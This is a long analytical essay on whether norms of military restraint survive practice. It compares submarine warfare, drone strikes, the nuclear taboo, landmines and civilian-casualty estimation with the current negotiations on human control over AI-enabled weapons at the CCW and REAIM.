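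Practice could also remove protection from ships that plainly deserved it. Suppose 95 of every 100 ships in an area are armed. A submarine captain who surfaces to check each one faces guns 95 times to spare five unarmed ships. He will probably stop checking, and those five then lose their protection even though the rule has not changed.

After the war, the international tribunal at Nuremberg tried Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines and later its whole navy. The judges did not convict him for attacks on armed British merchant ships, but they found that he had broken the Protocol by ordering crews to sink neutral ships in zones Germany had declared, and by forbidding rescues. His defence argued that aircraft had made rescue too dangerous. The judges answered that a commander who could not rescue the people aboard had to let the ship pass, according to the judgment reproduced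 by the French history website PHDN.

The Nuremberg judges found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had breached the rules of submarine warfare, but because of the Allies' own conduct, they based none of his ten-year sentence on these breaches. Britain had announced in May 1940 that it would sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. Admiral Chester Nimitz had also told the tribunal that the United States waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day at war. A later commander could conclude either that the rule still existed or that breaking it was safe if enough others did the same.

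The ban on killing shipwrecked survivors fared better in the trials. A British court condemned a U-boat captain, Heinz Eck, and two of his officers to death for spending about five hours attacking the survivors of a Greek steamer. Yet American aircraft and boats had killed Japanese survivors after the Battle of the Bismarck Sea in 1943, and Mallison and Mallison note that nobody investigated.

Scholars still disagree about whether the rule on merchant ships is dead. Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn judged it dead or dying, but *Why norms rarely die* rejects that verdict on the grounds that compliance with norms rises and falls and their interpretation shifts. There have been few chances to test the rule, as the Lieber Institute counted only three submarine attacks between 1945 and early 2025, all on warships. A paper in the archive of the Naval Submarine League, an American association, examines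 whether a commander defending Taiwan could lawfully sink Chinese merchant ships by submarine. The paper evidently treats such an order as possible, but as needing a legal defence.

### Targeted killing by drone

The law on drone strikes has weakened but not collapsed. The UN Charter forbids states from using force against one another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. In July 2001 the American ambassador to Israel, Martin Indyk, publicly condemned Israel's targeted killings of Palestinians as extrajudicial. Sixteen months later a CIA drone killed six people in a car in Yemen, and strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia became routine over the following decade.

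American officials widened the exception to the old rule without rejecting the rule itself. They argued that a state may use force on another's territory if the government there is "unwilling or unable" to stop an armed group. They also reinterpreted the word "imminent", which traditionally limited self-defence against attacks that had not yet happened. In a paper leaked in 2013, the Justice Department held that a threat could be imminent without clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future. Officials kept using the word, but the condition it described became much easier to meet. Bode fears the same will happen to "human control".

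Bode distinguishes two kinds of order to describe the result. The legal order consists of treaties and established custom. The normative order is wider, and includes unwritten expectations and all the accepted readings of the law. Drone strikes have not changed customary law, because custom requires a general practice that states accept as law, and states disagree about these strikes. But in her view, the practice has opened a disputed area between the two orders, where the law on self-defence restrains governments less because they no longer share an understanding of it.

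Other governments have since used the same methods and some of the same arguments. In 2015, Britain killed one of its own citizens in Syria with a drone and claimed self-defence. A UN investigator, Agnès Callamard, concluded that the American drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in 2020 was unlawful. In September 2025, the United States began attacking boats that it accused of carrying drugs, and many lawyers and UN officials again objected.

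After more than twenty years of strikes, governments still feel obliged to justify them and critics still reject the justifications. This suggests that repetition alone does not create a norm, although it may have made the strikes ordinary inside the governments that carry them out. Callamard's report did not stop later strikes, and the legal dispute now has little visible effect on how often they occur.

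### Nuclear weapons and the people who control them

In the 1950s many American leaders expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary. Admiral Arthur Radford, the country's most senior officer, predicted in 1956 that their use would be accepted worldwide as soon as people could get hold of them. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, Tannenwald (2005) asks why this did not happen.

Nina Tannenwald attributes the non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945 to a taboo, a shared belief that using them first is wrong. She distinguishes this belief from the non-use itself and traces it to four sources. Protest movements pressured governments, and about 500 million people signed a petition against the bomb in 1950. The Soviet Union encouraged the stigma because the United States had the stronger arsenal. Individual leaders recoiled from the bomb, including President Truman, who had ordered the attacks on Japan and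 later said that it "isn't a military weapon". Finally, each year without nuclear use strengthened the expectation that the weapons would remain unused.

The last route closely resembles Bode's account of how practices become norms. But in Tannenwald's history it operated alongside loud public argument, and against the wishes of the American government, which wanted to keep the option of using the bomb. Her evidence of a norm is correspondingly broad, and includes what leaders said in private, UN resolutions and changes in military plans, as well as the absence of nuclear attacks.

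People also had to create the distinction between nuclear and other weapons. In 1945 the US Air Force saw the bomb as an addition to its existing bombing plans, and about 86 per cent of Americans in one survey approved of its use on Japan. Truman gave custody of the weapons to a civilian commission in 1946 and reserved the decision to use them for the president. Two years later a UN commission put them into a new category, weapons of mass destruction.

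Physical controls came later and were weaker than Truman's decision suggests. The armed forces later regained custody, and President Eisenhower allowed some commanders to use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they could not reach him, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?*. From 1962 the Kennedy administration had American weapons in Europe fitted with permissive action links, which are locks that keep a weapon from working until someone enters a code. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the Air Force kept the code for a similar lock on its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force denied this. If Blair was right, a unit that valued speed defeated the purpose of the lock without removing it.

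Under the two-person rule, nobody may handle or launch a nuclear weapon alone. Two officers in a Minuteman launch centre must turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. The rule guards against a rogue or deranged officer, but it does not require either officer to judge the order. In 1973 Major Harold Hering asked during launch training how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him. Launch officers can stop a launch, but their training discourages the deliberation that human agency requires. The president can deliberate, but can also order a launch without anyone else's agreement.

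Survey experiments cast doubt on how strongly the American public holds the nuclear taboo. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2013) asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a terrorist laboratory. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to succeed, and about half did when it was twice as likely to succeed. Sagan and Valentino (2017) later described a war in which a nuclear attack on an Iranian city would save 20,000 American soldiers. More than half of respondents preferred the attack if it would kill 100,000 civilians, and nearly half still did if it would kill two million.

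These answers are hard to reconcile with a belief that nuclear use is unthinkable. They are less damaging to Tannenwald's claim about governments, because her strongest evidence comes from officials, while respondents spent a few minutes on a story and had no allies, advisers or enemy arsenals to consider. But the surveys suggest that a president who broke the taboo would not necessarily face public revulsion, and one of her four routes depends on public pressure.

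Human control became part of nuclear diplomacy on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was notable because the two countries are rivals, but it was easy to reach because neither leader wanted to hand that decision to a machine. The statement did not define this control, provide a way to verify it, or mention the warnings and analysis a president receives before deciding. Fujimoto and Benz describe an American strategy from 2022 that aims to connect nuclear command systems to a wider military network in which AI sorts and analyses incoming data. A president could then keep full control of the decision and still depend on software for all information about the attack.

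### Anti-personnel mines

Campaigners built the norm against landmines in public and in a few years. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines began in 1992, and governments signed a treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. More than 160 states eventually joined and destroyed over 55 million stored mines. Russia, China and the United States stayed out, but the United States used almost no anti-personnel mines after 1991, apart from its existing minefields in Korea. The norm therefore probably influenced the United States even though it never accepted the treaty.

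The Mine Ban Treaty bans mines that a person sets off by presence, proximity or contact, but not the same explosives if a soldier has to fire them. Its members therefore may not use an American Claymore mine with a tripwire, but they may use one with a cable and a hand-held trigger. The drafters were thinking about farmers and children, but they made the ban depend on whether the victim sets off the weapon or someone decides to fire it.

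The norm had little effect on Russia, which has laid enormous numbers of mines in Ukraine since 2022. In November 2024 the United States agreed to supply anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, a party to the treaty. In spring 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland announced that they would leave it, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine declared that it was suspending the treaty, which has no provision for suspension.

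The five governments justified their withdrawal at length, saying that the military threat from Russia had grown, that their soldiers needed every option and that they would still protect civilians. Giving such reasons is one sign that a norm still has force, and leaving by the treaty's own procedure is different from secretly laying mines, but the reasons do not make a minefield safer. All five countries border Russia, as does Norway, which decided to stay. The threat therefore made withdrawal attractive but not inevitable.

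### Estimating civilian casualties

The last case, estimating civilian deaths, began as a staff procedure. Before an air strike, American planners estimate how many civilians it may kill, based on the weapon's blast, the type of building and the number of people likely to be there at that hour. If the estimate exceeds a preset limit, the decision goes to a more senior officer.

Precision weapons made such a procedure worthwhile. Wrage recalls in *Compliance with Aerial Bombing Norms* that American bomber crews in the Second World War joked that they could hit any city so long as it was big enough. Later crews could choose a single building or even a window, so people could blame them for choosing badly. In February 1991 American bombs killed more than 400 civilians in a Baghdad shelter that planners had taken for a command post. Senior commanders then began personally reviewing targets in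 the city. Over the next two decades the armed forces turned such reviews into a formal method with its own software, training and levels of approval, and NATO adopted a similar one.

A method can become compulsory without restraining its users much. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, any strike that planners expected to kill more than 30 civilians needed approval from the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld. The New York Times reported in July 2003 that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that Rumsfeld had approved them all. The requirement meant that someone had to consider the expected civilian deaths. It may also have discouraged officers from proposing other strikes, or led them to choose smaller bombs, but the approvals alone are not evidence of that.

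The estimates also assume that planners have identified the target correctly. In an investigation published in 2017, the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of more than 100 air strikes in northern Iraq and found that about one in five had killed civilians. The American-led coalition had acknowledged civilian deaths in about one in 157 strikes. Poor intelligence explained many of the deaths that Khan and Gopal documented, and even accurate blast estimates would not have prevented those.

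By then journalists, aid groups and members of Congress expected the Pentagon to estimate civilian harm beforehand and investigate it afterwards. The Pentagon accepted much of this in a 2022 plan, which expanded the civilian-harm teams that Hegseth later cut. Former officials protested and Congress had written some of the work into law, but neither prevented the cuts. The military still calculates blast and casualties, as far as is publicly known, but far fewer people now have the job of questioning what goes into the calculations.

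### Five explanations compared

Several features might explain why some of these norms lasted. The table gives a rough judgement of each.

| Case | Can outsiders see a breach? | Military usefulness of the restricted conduct | Do rivals show the same restraint? | Who controls the conduct? | Is the line clear? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | Often | High | No, after the first weeks | Navies | Clear on rescue, unclear on "merchant ship" | Rule collapsed in wartime |
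| Targeted killing | Partly | High | Few rivals had armed drones at first | Intelligence agencies and armed forces | No | Practice spread, law still disputed |
| Nuclear use | Yes | Low in most wars | Yes | Heads of government | Yes | Non-use since 1945 |
| Anti-personnel mines | Usually, once people find them | Modest until 2022 | Not Russia | Armies | Yes | Most members remain, five left |
| Strikes without careful civilian-harm review | Rarely | Varies with the war | Largely irrelevant | Commanders and their staff | Only on who must approve | Became expected, then lost staff |

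Visibility helps a weapon's critics, but it was not enough on its own to protect norms limiting the weapon's use. The campaign against landmines succeeded partly because doctors and journalists could show what mines did to people years after the soldiers had left. But submarines kept sinking merchant ships even though this was widely known, and drone strikes have continued even though they are visible, at least to people who live nearby.

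A weapon's usefulness seems to explain more about whether norms against it held. Governments kept the submarine and the drone because they worked, and the mine treaty lost members when mines began to look necessary again. Lin (2017) observes that navies ignored humanitarian limits on submarines when those limits made the submarines less effective, and suggests that the laws of war may also be ignored once AI-enabled weapons are everywhere.

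But armed forces also disagree about what is useful. Legro (1994) points out in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* that in 1939 governments wanted limits on submarine attacks, the bombing of civilians and poison gas, and regarded all three as militarily significant. The limits on submarine attacks and bombing failed, but the limit on gas held between the main European enemies. It could easily have ended in December 1943, when a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari accidentally released mustard gas from an American ship. The Allies kept the release secret, and neither side began using gas.

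Legro gives an organisational explanation, in which officers treat an incident as proof that the enemy has broken the rule if the forbidden method suits the way their service likes to fight, and play the incident down if it does not. This explains the difference between submarines and gas better than the weapons' usefulness alone does, provided that researchers establish a service's preferences from its pre-war plans and exercises. Inferring them from what the service did in the war would be circular.

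The same idea fits the later cases reasonably well. The US Air Force would probably have absorbed the atomic bomb into its ordinary plans if Truman had let it. The civilian-harm teams did not belong to a powerful service, so a defence secretary who disliked their work could remove most of them. But organisational control cannot explain the mine withdrawals, because elected governments decided on them in response to a neighbour's war.

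Reciprocity, meaning restraint in return for restraint, has a mixed record. A norm can break when one side's restraint is not returned. In September 1942 a U-boat sank the British troop ship Laconia, which was carrying 1,800 Italian prisoners. The U-boat's captain called for help in rescuing the survivors, offered not to attack ships that came, and took lifeboats in tow. An American aircraft bombed the submarine during the rescue. Dönitz then ordered his U-boat crews to stop rescuing survivors.

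But a norm can last without reciprocity. A chapter on chemical and nuclear weapons in *The Culture of National Security* notes that the United States did not use gas against Japan, although Japan posed no threat of retaliation in kind and gas offered a clear military advantage. Most members of the mine treaty have also kept to it for more than a quarter of a century, while Russia and China refused to join. Most of these members had little reason to fear a land invasion, though, so reciprocity may matter mainly to states that expect to fight soon.

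A clear line helped in all the cases where restraint lasted. With nuclear weapons, for example, any use at all crosses the line. The line need not make moral sense. Legro remarks that the Allies burned Japanese soldiers alive in caves with flame-throwers at a time when some considered gas illegitimate for the same task. Where a rule depended on a term such as "imminent" or "merchant ship", governments could keep the rule while changing what it covered. But a clear line was not always enough. Navies broke the submarine rule on rescue, which the Nuremberg judges called explicit.

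No single feature separates the successful norms from the failed ones. In the most plausible combination, the norm draws a clear line and the responsible organisation does not badly want to cross it. But with five cases and five explanations, some combination was almost bound to fit, and another historian might fill in several cells of the table differently. Poison gas also fits this combination, but it is only one more case.

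### Where the comparisons with AI fail

On this reading, the prospects for human agency in targeting look poor, because the line is unclear and armed forces badly want the speed that software gives them. But each older case differs from AI in important ways.

When a submarine broke the Protocol, a ship went missing, and there were often survivors who could say whether it had given a warning. A strike leaves the same crater whether the officer who approved the target thought for an hour or not at all, so even a complete list of American strikes would not show how people chose them. Today's submarine commanders are a closer parallel. The Lieber Institute explains that they can seldom risk raising a periscope near a capable enemy, so they identify targets by sound. Like the crew of an air defence battery, they have to rely on instruments to identify what they cannot see.

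Governments had to defend drone strikes themselves, because the strikes crossed borders and killed people. Nothing comparable forces them to disclose whether software proposed a target. A government can give the same legal justification for a strike that an analyst planned over a month and for a strike on a target that software listed that morning. AI can therefore change how people decide on strikes without provoking the public dispute that has kept the law on targeted killing unsettled.

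Researchers who want arms control for AI often compare it to nuclear weapons, and Fujimoto and Benz do so while acknowledging the comparison's limits. Governments developed nuclear weapons, but private companies lead in AI. Nuclear weapons need large facilities and changed over decades, while AI is digital and may change before negotiators finish a treaty. Compliance is also much harder to verify for AI. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors could measure neutrons from a Soviet missile's warheads to tell whether it was a banned missile or a permitted one that looked identical on the outside. Researchers have no equally accepted measurement for predicting what a trained AI model will do.

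Military AI is also used on a much larger scale than nuclear weapons. No American missile crew has ever received a real launch order, so the Air Force can require two officers, two keys and a strict procedure for a launch. In the Iran war, by contrast, American forces hit hundreds of targets a day. Copying the two-person rule would at least double the number of people reviewing targets, or halve the time spent on each target. The simplest feature of the nuclear norm is that the weapon is never used, which has no equivalent for military AI because nobody proposes to stop using all of it.

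Applied to AI, the mine treaty's distinction would ban weapons that fire without a person's command and allow those that a person fires. This rule would be harder to verify for drones than for mines. A mine's trigger is a physical part, such as a tripwire, that an inspector can see, and inspectors can also watch soldiers destroy a stockpile. A drone that needs a person's approval to fire today may not need it after a software update or a change of setting, and it will look the same. The rule would also not cover decision-support software, which Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons leaves out too.

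Casualty estimation is the practice most similar to AI-supported targeting, and some forces already use software for both. With the older formulas, an analyst could check an estimate by looking up the blast radius and the assumed number of residents, then redoing the calculation. Analysts can't check a model trained on data this way, and its estimate for the same building may change after its developers retrain it.

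## How written rules and practice act on each other

The London Protocol left "merchant ship" undefined, and navies defined it themselves once they were at war. Practice also affects the rules that governments are now writing for autonomous weapons. Many of these governments already own weapons that the rules might cover, and their existing practice limits the wording they will accept. The rules they agree on will then affect practice only if armed forces build them into their orders, purchases and training courses.

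### When conduct counts as law

Custom is one of two established ways in which states' conduct can change their obligations under international law. The statute of the International Court of Justice describes it as "a general practice accepted as law". For a custom to form, enough states must act in a similar way because they think the law requires or permits it. In 1927 France argued before the court's predecessor that states seldom prosecuted foreign sailors for collisions on the high seas, and so had no right to. The judges answered that such restraint could create a rule only if states had held back out of a sense of duty.

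Practice also affects written rules through treaty interpretation. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters take account of later practice that establishes the parties' agreement on what a treaty means. For example, the UN Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the five permanent members for most important Security Council decisions. Read literally, this wording would let an abstention by any of them block a decision. For decades, the Council's members treated abstentions as not blocking decisions, and in 1971 the International Court of Justice accepted that reading even though the wording had not been amended.

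Practice could also change what the rule on checking targets requires. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is not civilian. If most armies came to verify targets in 30 seconds, and their governments openly defended this as all that a fast war allows, the standard could fall. It could also rise, because software that compares an old database entry with a recent satellite image makes feasible a check that might once have taken an analyst an afternoon. An army that had such software but didn't use it would struggle to argue that it had done everything feasible.

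Bode distinguishes "state practice" in this legal sense from "state practices" in a wider, sociological sense. The second covers all the patterned things that officials, engineers and crews do, including work that nobody has connected to a legal position, such as laying out a console. These practices need not be uniform across states or accompanied by a stated belief about the law. Bode argues that they can still change what governments consider appropriate, and so weaken the law's restraining effect without changing the law.

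Secrecy matters much more for legal norms than for norms in the wider sense. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, explains in its 2018 commentary on identifying customary law that conduct counts only if other states know about it. Their silence can count as acceptance, but only if they were able to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. A crew's habit of deciding within three seconds therefore cannot create custom while other states don't know about it. But the next crew can still learn from it what a competent operator does, so professional standards can change without the publicity that a change in custom requires.

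### An American rule built around existing weapons

Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomy in weapons, both shapes practice and is shaped by it. The defence department's January 2023 version keeps the older requirement of "appropriate" human judgement. It also requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service.

Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including human-supervised weapons that defend a ship or base against attacks too fast or too numerous to handle one by one. The Phalanx, which fits this description, had been in service for more than thirty years when the department wrote the first version of the directive in 2012, so the exemption very probably followed existing practice. Weapons that attack only targets or target groups selected by an operator are also exempt, and the deputy defence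 secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

The directive also requires designers to provide controls that trained operators can readily understand, that give feedback on the system's status, and that include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements correspond to parts of human agency, and engineers can build and test them. The directive has much less on how long operators get to decide, so a weapon could meet all three requirements and still give its operator ten seconds.

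The directive governs weapon systems, so its other large gap is software that only proposes targets. Most of what Maven does would fall outside the directive. Since December 2023 the law has required the department to tell Congress within 30 days if it changes the directive.

### How a rule reaches the operator

Operators seldom read treaties, so a rule has to pass through doctrine, legal review, procurement and training before it affects their work. It can lose much of its content in the process.

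Doctrine, a force's written guidance on how to fight, can turn a general duty into an instruction, as when a member of the mine treaty teaches soldiers to fire a Claymore only by hand. Legal reviews come earlier in a weapon's life. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires member states that develop or buy a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the Protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

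A weapons review depends heavily on what the lawyers assume about the crew. If a manufacturer says that the operator of a loitering munition will have a clear picture of the target for a full minute before impact, the lawyers might reasonably approve the munition on that basis. But if jamming later cuts the minute to five seconds, or crews get used to approving at a glance, the review's assumptions no longer hold. A new review after each software update would help with changes to the machine, but it would miss changes in the crew's habits unless somebody reported them. Whether Article 36 covers decision-support software at all is also unsettled, since governments can disagree about whether a program that lists targets is a "means or method of warfare".

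The UN's disarmament office lists a briefing on military procurement by SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, among the events at the Geneva talks (UNODA, 2026). SIPRI's notice describes procurement as the phase in which officials specify requirements for human-machine interaction and carry out legal reviews. Officials must then turn a vague phrase such as "appropriate" judgement into a number or a test that a supplier can build to. If the treaty doesn't provide one, the buyer is likely to base it on what its armed forces already do.

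Training may then restore some of what the contract left out, or leave out more. The same UNODA page lists four workshops in which UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, asked diplomats to apply the law to realistic scenarios. An officers' course could use such scenarios too. The lesson would depend on whether the instructor rewarded the correct legal answer or the fastest one.

### From "interaction" to "control and human judgment"

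The Geneva negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its members add detailed rules through protocols, most recently in 2003. A group of governmental experts, open to all members, has worked on autonomous weapons for about a decade. The group's language on the human role has become more specific, though not steadily.

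| Date | Text | Words on the human role | What they left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Guiding principles | "Human-machine interaction", which "may take various forms" | How much interaction is enough |
| November 2024 | Chair's working draft | A ban on use without "context-appropriate human control and judgement" | Who decides what suits the context |
| December 2025 | Chair's working draft | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Whether control can come before the weapon picks a target |
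| July 2026 | Draft final report | A requirement for human judgement and control, with four measures to apply it | Whether the requirement goes beyond existing law |
| 4 September 2026 | Agreed elements | "Control and human judgment", as delegates described it | Who or what exercises the control |

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes the ban in the 2024 draft. How much the ban prohibited depended on the term "context-appropriate". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, asked governments in 2025 whether the term meant that people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the system selects a target by itself. If the term does mean this, the ban would allow an unsupervised weapon confined to an empty stretch of sea, and perhaps one released over a wider area for six hours.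 This is the same dispute over preset limits, now between governments.

The position of the phrase in the draft also mattered. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains that the chair moved it from the section on existing humanitarian law to the section on duties specific to these weapons. The phrase could have passed for a restatement of existing law where it was, but the move made it look more like a new obligation, so governments that wanted no new obligations had good reason to object.

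According to the machine transcript of United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair presented a revised text on the Thursday of the last week of talks, which began on 31 August 2026. He explained that he had removed a paragraph because some delegations would not accept "shall", which implies a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already had. Austria said that the paragraph had covered manufacturing. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) contained a similar paragraph against the making, acquisition or transfer by states of autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. Its removal was a serious loss for the AI lifecycle, because the paragraph set a clear rule for decisions made long before anyone uses a weapon.

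A smaller change bears directly on human agency. The chair said that "an understanding is difficult to ensure", so the text would instead ensure that a system "can be understood". A state could meet the earlier wording only if somebody understood the weapon, but it might meet the new wording with a good manual, even if no operator had read it. The new wording has the advantage of being easier to verify, but human agency requires the operators to understand the weapon.

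The word order also changed, from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment", the phrase that both the chair and the Turkish delegate used in September. "Human" most naturally describes both nouns in the earlier phrase, but the later one leaves unclear whether control must be human. A government could therefore argue that software limits on where a weapon may fly count as control. This reading relies on machine-transcribed speeches, and the measures that accompany the phrase may rule it out.

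Other parts of the agreed elements are stricter than might have been expected. Hours before their adoption, the chair put on record how the group understood the paragraph describing an autonomous weapon, according to a United Nations transcript. The paragraph covers systems based on what each "is capable of" doing, whatever its designers intended. A loitering munition with an autonomous mode that its owner never uses would therefore count. This closes the gap that the 2017 British definition left open by reserving the word "autonomous" for machines far more advanced than any in service.

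The same paragraph distinguishes a group of targets that personnel have identified, such as one particular formation, from a category within which the system chooses its own targets. The description would probably exclude a drone that follows a tank its operator has marked, but it would include a drone told to find any tank. The American directive makes a similar distinction.

Governments also used the final hours to protect their own practice. Türkiye, whose industry makes the Kargu-2, stated that the text's references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards". It added that they should not be read as requiring constant human control in every phase, and that one paragraph still allowed autonomous functions, including for self-protection and navigation, within limits a person had authorised. Türkiye also denied that it was recognising any of the text as customary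 law. Without such a statement, lawyers might cite Türkiye's agreement as evidence of what it accepts as law.

Russia took a similar position a week later. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate calls human control an important element of compliance with humanitarian law, then says that the "specific forms and methods" of control should be left to states. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. The elements were therefore a compromise in which every government accepted the principle and several kept the right to decide what it means for them.

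The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) nevertheless wanted to keep much of the July draft. In a working paper for the last session, the ICRC (2026) singled out the four measures on judgement and control, a prohibition on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, and requirements for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. It also proposed adding a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly.

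### What the Review Conference decided

The experts' mandate ended with their report, so the members had to decide what to do with it at the Review Conference, which meets every five years. The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and finished after four in the morning on Saturday the 21st.

*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama made the most ambitious request, for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. The Peruvian ambassador who chaired the CCW committee proposed a slower schedule, with 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. The United States and Russia had made clear that they preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines. The United Kingdom and China asked in September for a mandate that everyone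 could accept, which left them room to support almost any outcome.

In a joint appeal published by Human Rights Watch (2026), an Amnesty International official urged governments to open negotiations before the weapons "become entrenched in military practice". This argument closely matches Bode's theory.

The members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. The experts may recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC regretted that the conference had not given a clear mandate to negotiate one. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* attributes the weak result to Russian opposition and reports that diplomats argued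 for hours over a few words.

The result still goes further than the previous mandate, under which the group was to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The group now has to write the instrument itself. But CCW members decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 can block the text, its legal form or both. Max Tegmark, who founded a campaigning institute on AI risk, complained that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year" (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*).

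Even a binding protocol would bind only the states that joined it. Supporters of a treaty therefore give up a lot when they weaken the text to reach consensus with governments that may never ratify it. Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to consider a process outside the CCW, like the one the campaign against landmines used in the 1990s. The case for staying is that Russia and the United States, which would not have agreed to anything outside the CCW, have at least agreed to the September elements, and other governments can now hold them to that text in argument.

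A voluntary instrument would still have some value. Procurement officials can copy a requirement from guidelines as easily as from a protocol, and a court or parliament can ask why they did not. The main difference is that a government can abandon a guideline without notice when it becomes inconvenient, whereas the five states that left the mine treaty had to announce their withdrawal, explain it and wait for it to take effect.

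### The REAIM summits

The Geneva talks cover only autonomous weapons. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have a wider scope that includes decision support, but produce only voluntary commitments.

At the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, around 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed the call for human oversight. About the same number endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

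This decline is hard to explain by the declaration's content alone, since it was not binding. Governments may have become less willing to sign even voluntary limits as AI became more useful to their forces, or the American government may have lost interest in such summits. Either way, the forum that covers software like Maven has lost the two countries whose practice matters most. Both remain in the Geneva talks, but whatever those talks produce would not cover an officer who approves a house as a target from a list of proposals.

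### Does a majority for binding rules contradict the theory?

About 100 states backed binding rules at the Review Conference. This is a serious objection to the practice-based theory, because so many governments would be unlikely to still be arguing in public about a norm that military practice had already settled out of sight. The numbers need some care, though, because the counts measure different things.

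In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to move towards negotiations based on the chair's draft (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*). By August 2026 more than 70 had done so, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). During the Review Conference, the same campaign counted 98 states that supported a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The largest number, 163, voted in a UN General Assembly committee on 29 October for a resolution calling for negotiations on "an instrument". The resolution left the instrument's legal form open, which makes it easier to support. Five states voted against it (Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States) and nine abstained.

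The objection succeeds against the strongest version of the theory. Between 2019 and 2026, public negotiation gave the principle of human control content that practice alone did not supply, such as the capability test and the four measures. The statements by Türkiye and Russia support the same conclusion, since neither government would have tried to limit the meaning of words that had no influence.

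It works much less well against a modest version, in which practice determines what the words require of a particular crew. Of the UN's 193 members, 30 did not vote for the October resolution, so if all 89 states thought to operate air defence systems are members, at least 59 of them voted yes. These governments evidently see no conflict between calling for rules and owning weapons that can leave an operator a few seconds to decide. Their votes are consistent with thinking that such weapons already provide enough control, as Bode would predict, but also with expecting the new rules to change how they use them.

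Better evidence would come from what the supporters do at home. If several of them wrote a minimum decision time into their next air defence contracts, or refused a munition with an unsupervised mode, the public debate would clearly be affecting practice. If they vote for a treaty but buy the same equipment as its opponents, the debate is shaping little beyond the written rules. The campaigners seem to see this danger. In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) objected to introducing one section's measures as something states do "in addition to their legal obligations", arguing that those measures should be obligations too.

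### What the public will accept

Voters might also restrain their governments. The best recent evidence comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), for which the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026 in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers registered their plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick convenient results afterwards.

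Each respondent judged six military uses of AI, three lethal and three non-lethal. In each set, the software supported a decision in one use, acted with a human in the loop in another and acted on its own in the third. Support was higher for the non-lethal uses and fell as automation increased. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in all nine countries.

People who reject machine decisions about life and death on principle opposed fully autonomous lethal force, but their principle made little difference to their support for the other uses. Jungherr and colleagues had expected them to oppose military AI in general. The best predictor of support across all six uses was a belief that AI is beneficial, followed by a hawkish view of foreign policy. People who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive of its military use, and the researchers suggest that some of them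 may regard military AI as a strategic necessity. They describe public opinion as "conditionally permissive".

Campaign polls give a more dramatic impression than the nine-country study. In one, published by the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark founded, 94 per cent of British respondents supported a treaty to control the use of AI weapons. Løvold, whose newsletter belongs to an advocacy group that favours new law, cites this poll. The two results are compatible, because a person can want such a treaty and still accept most military uses of AI.

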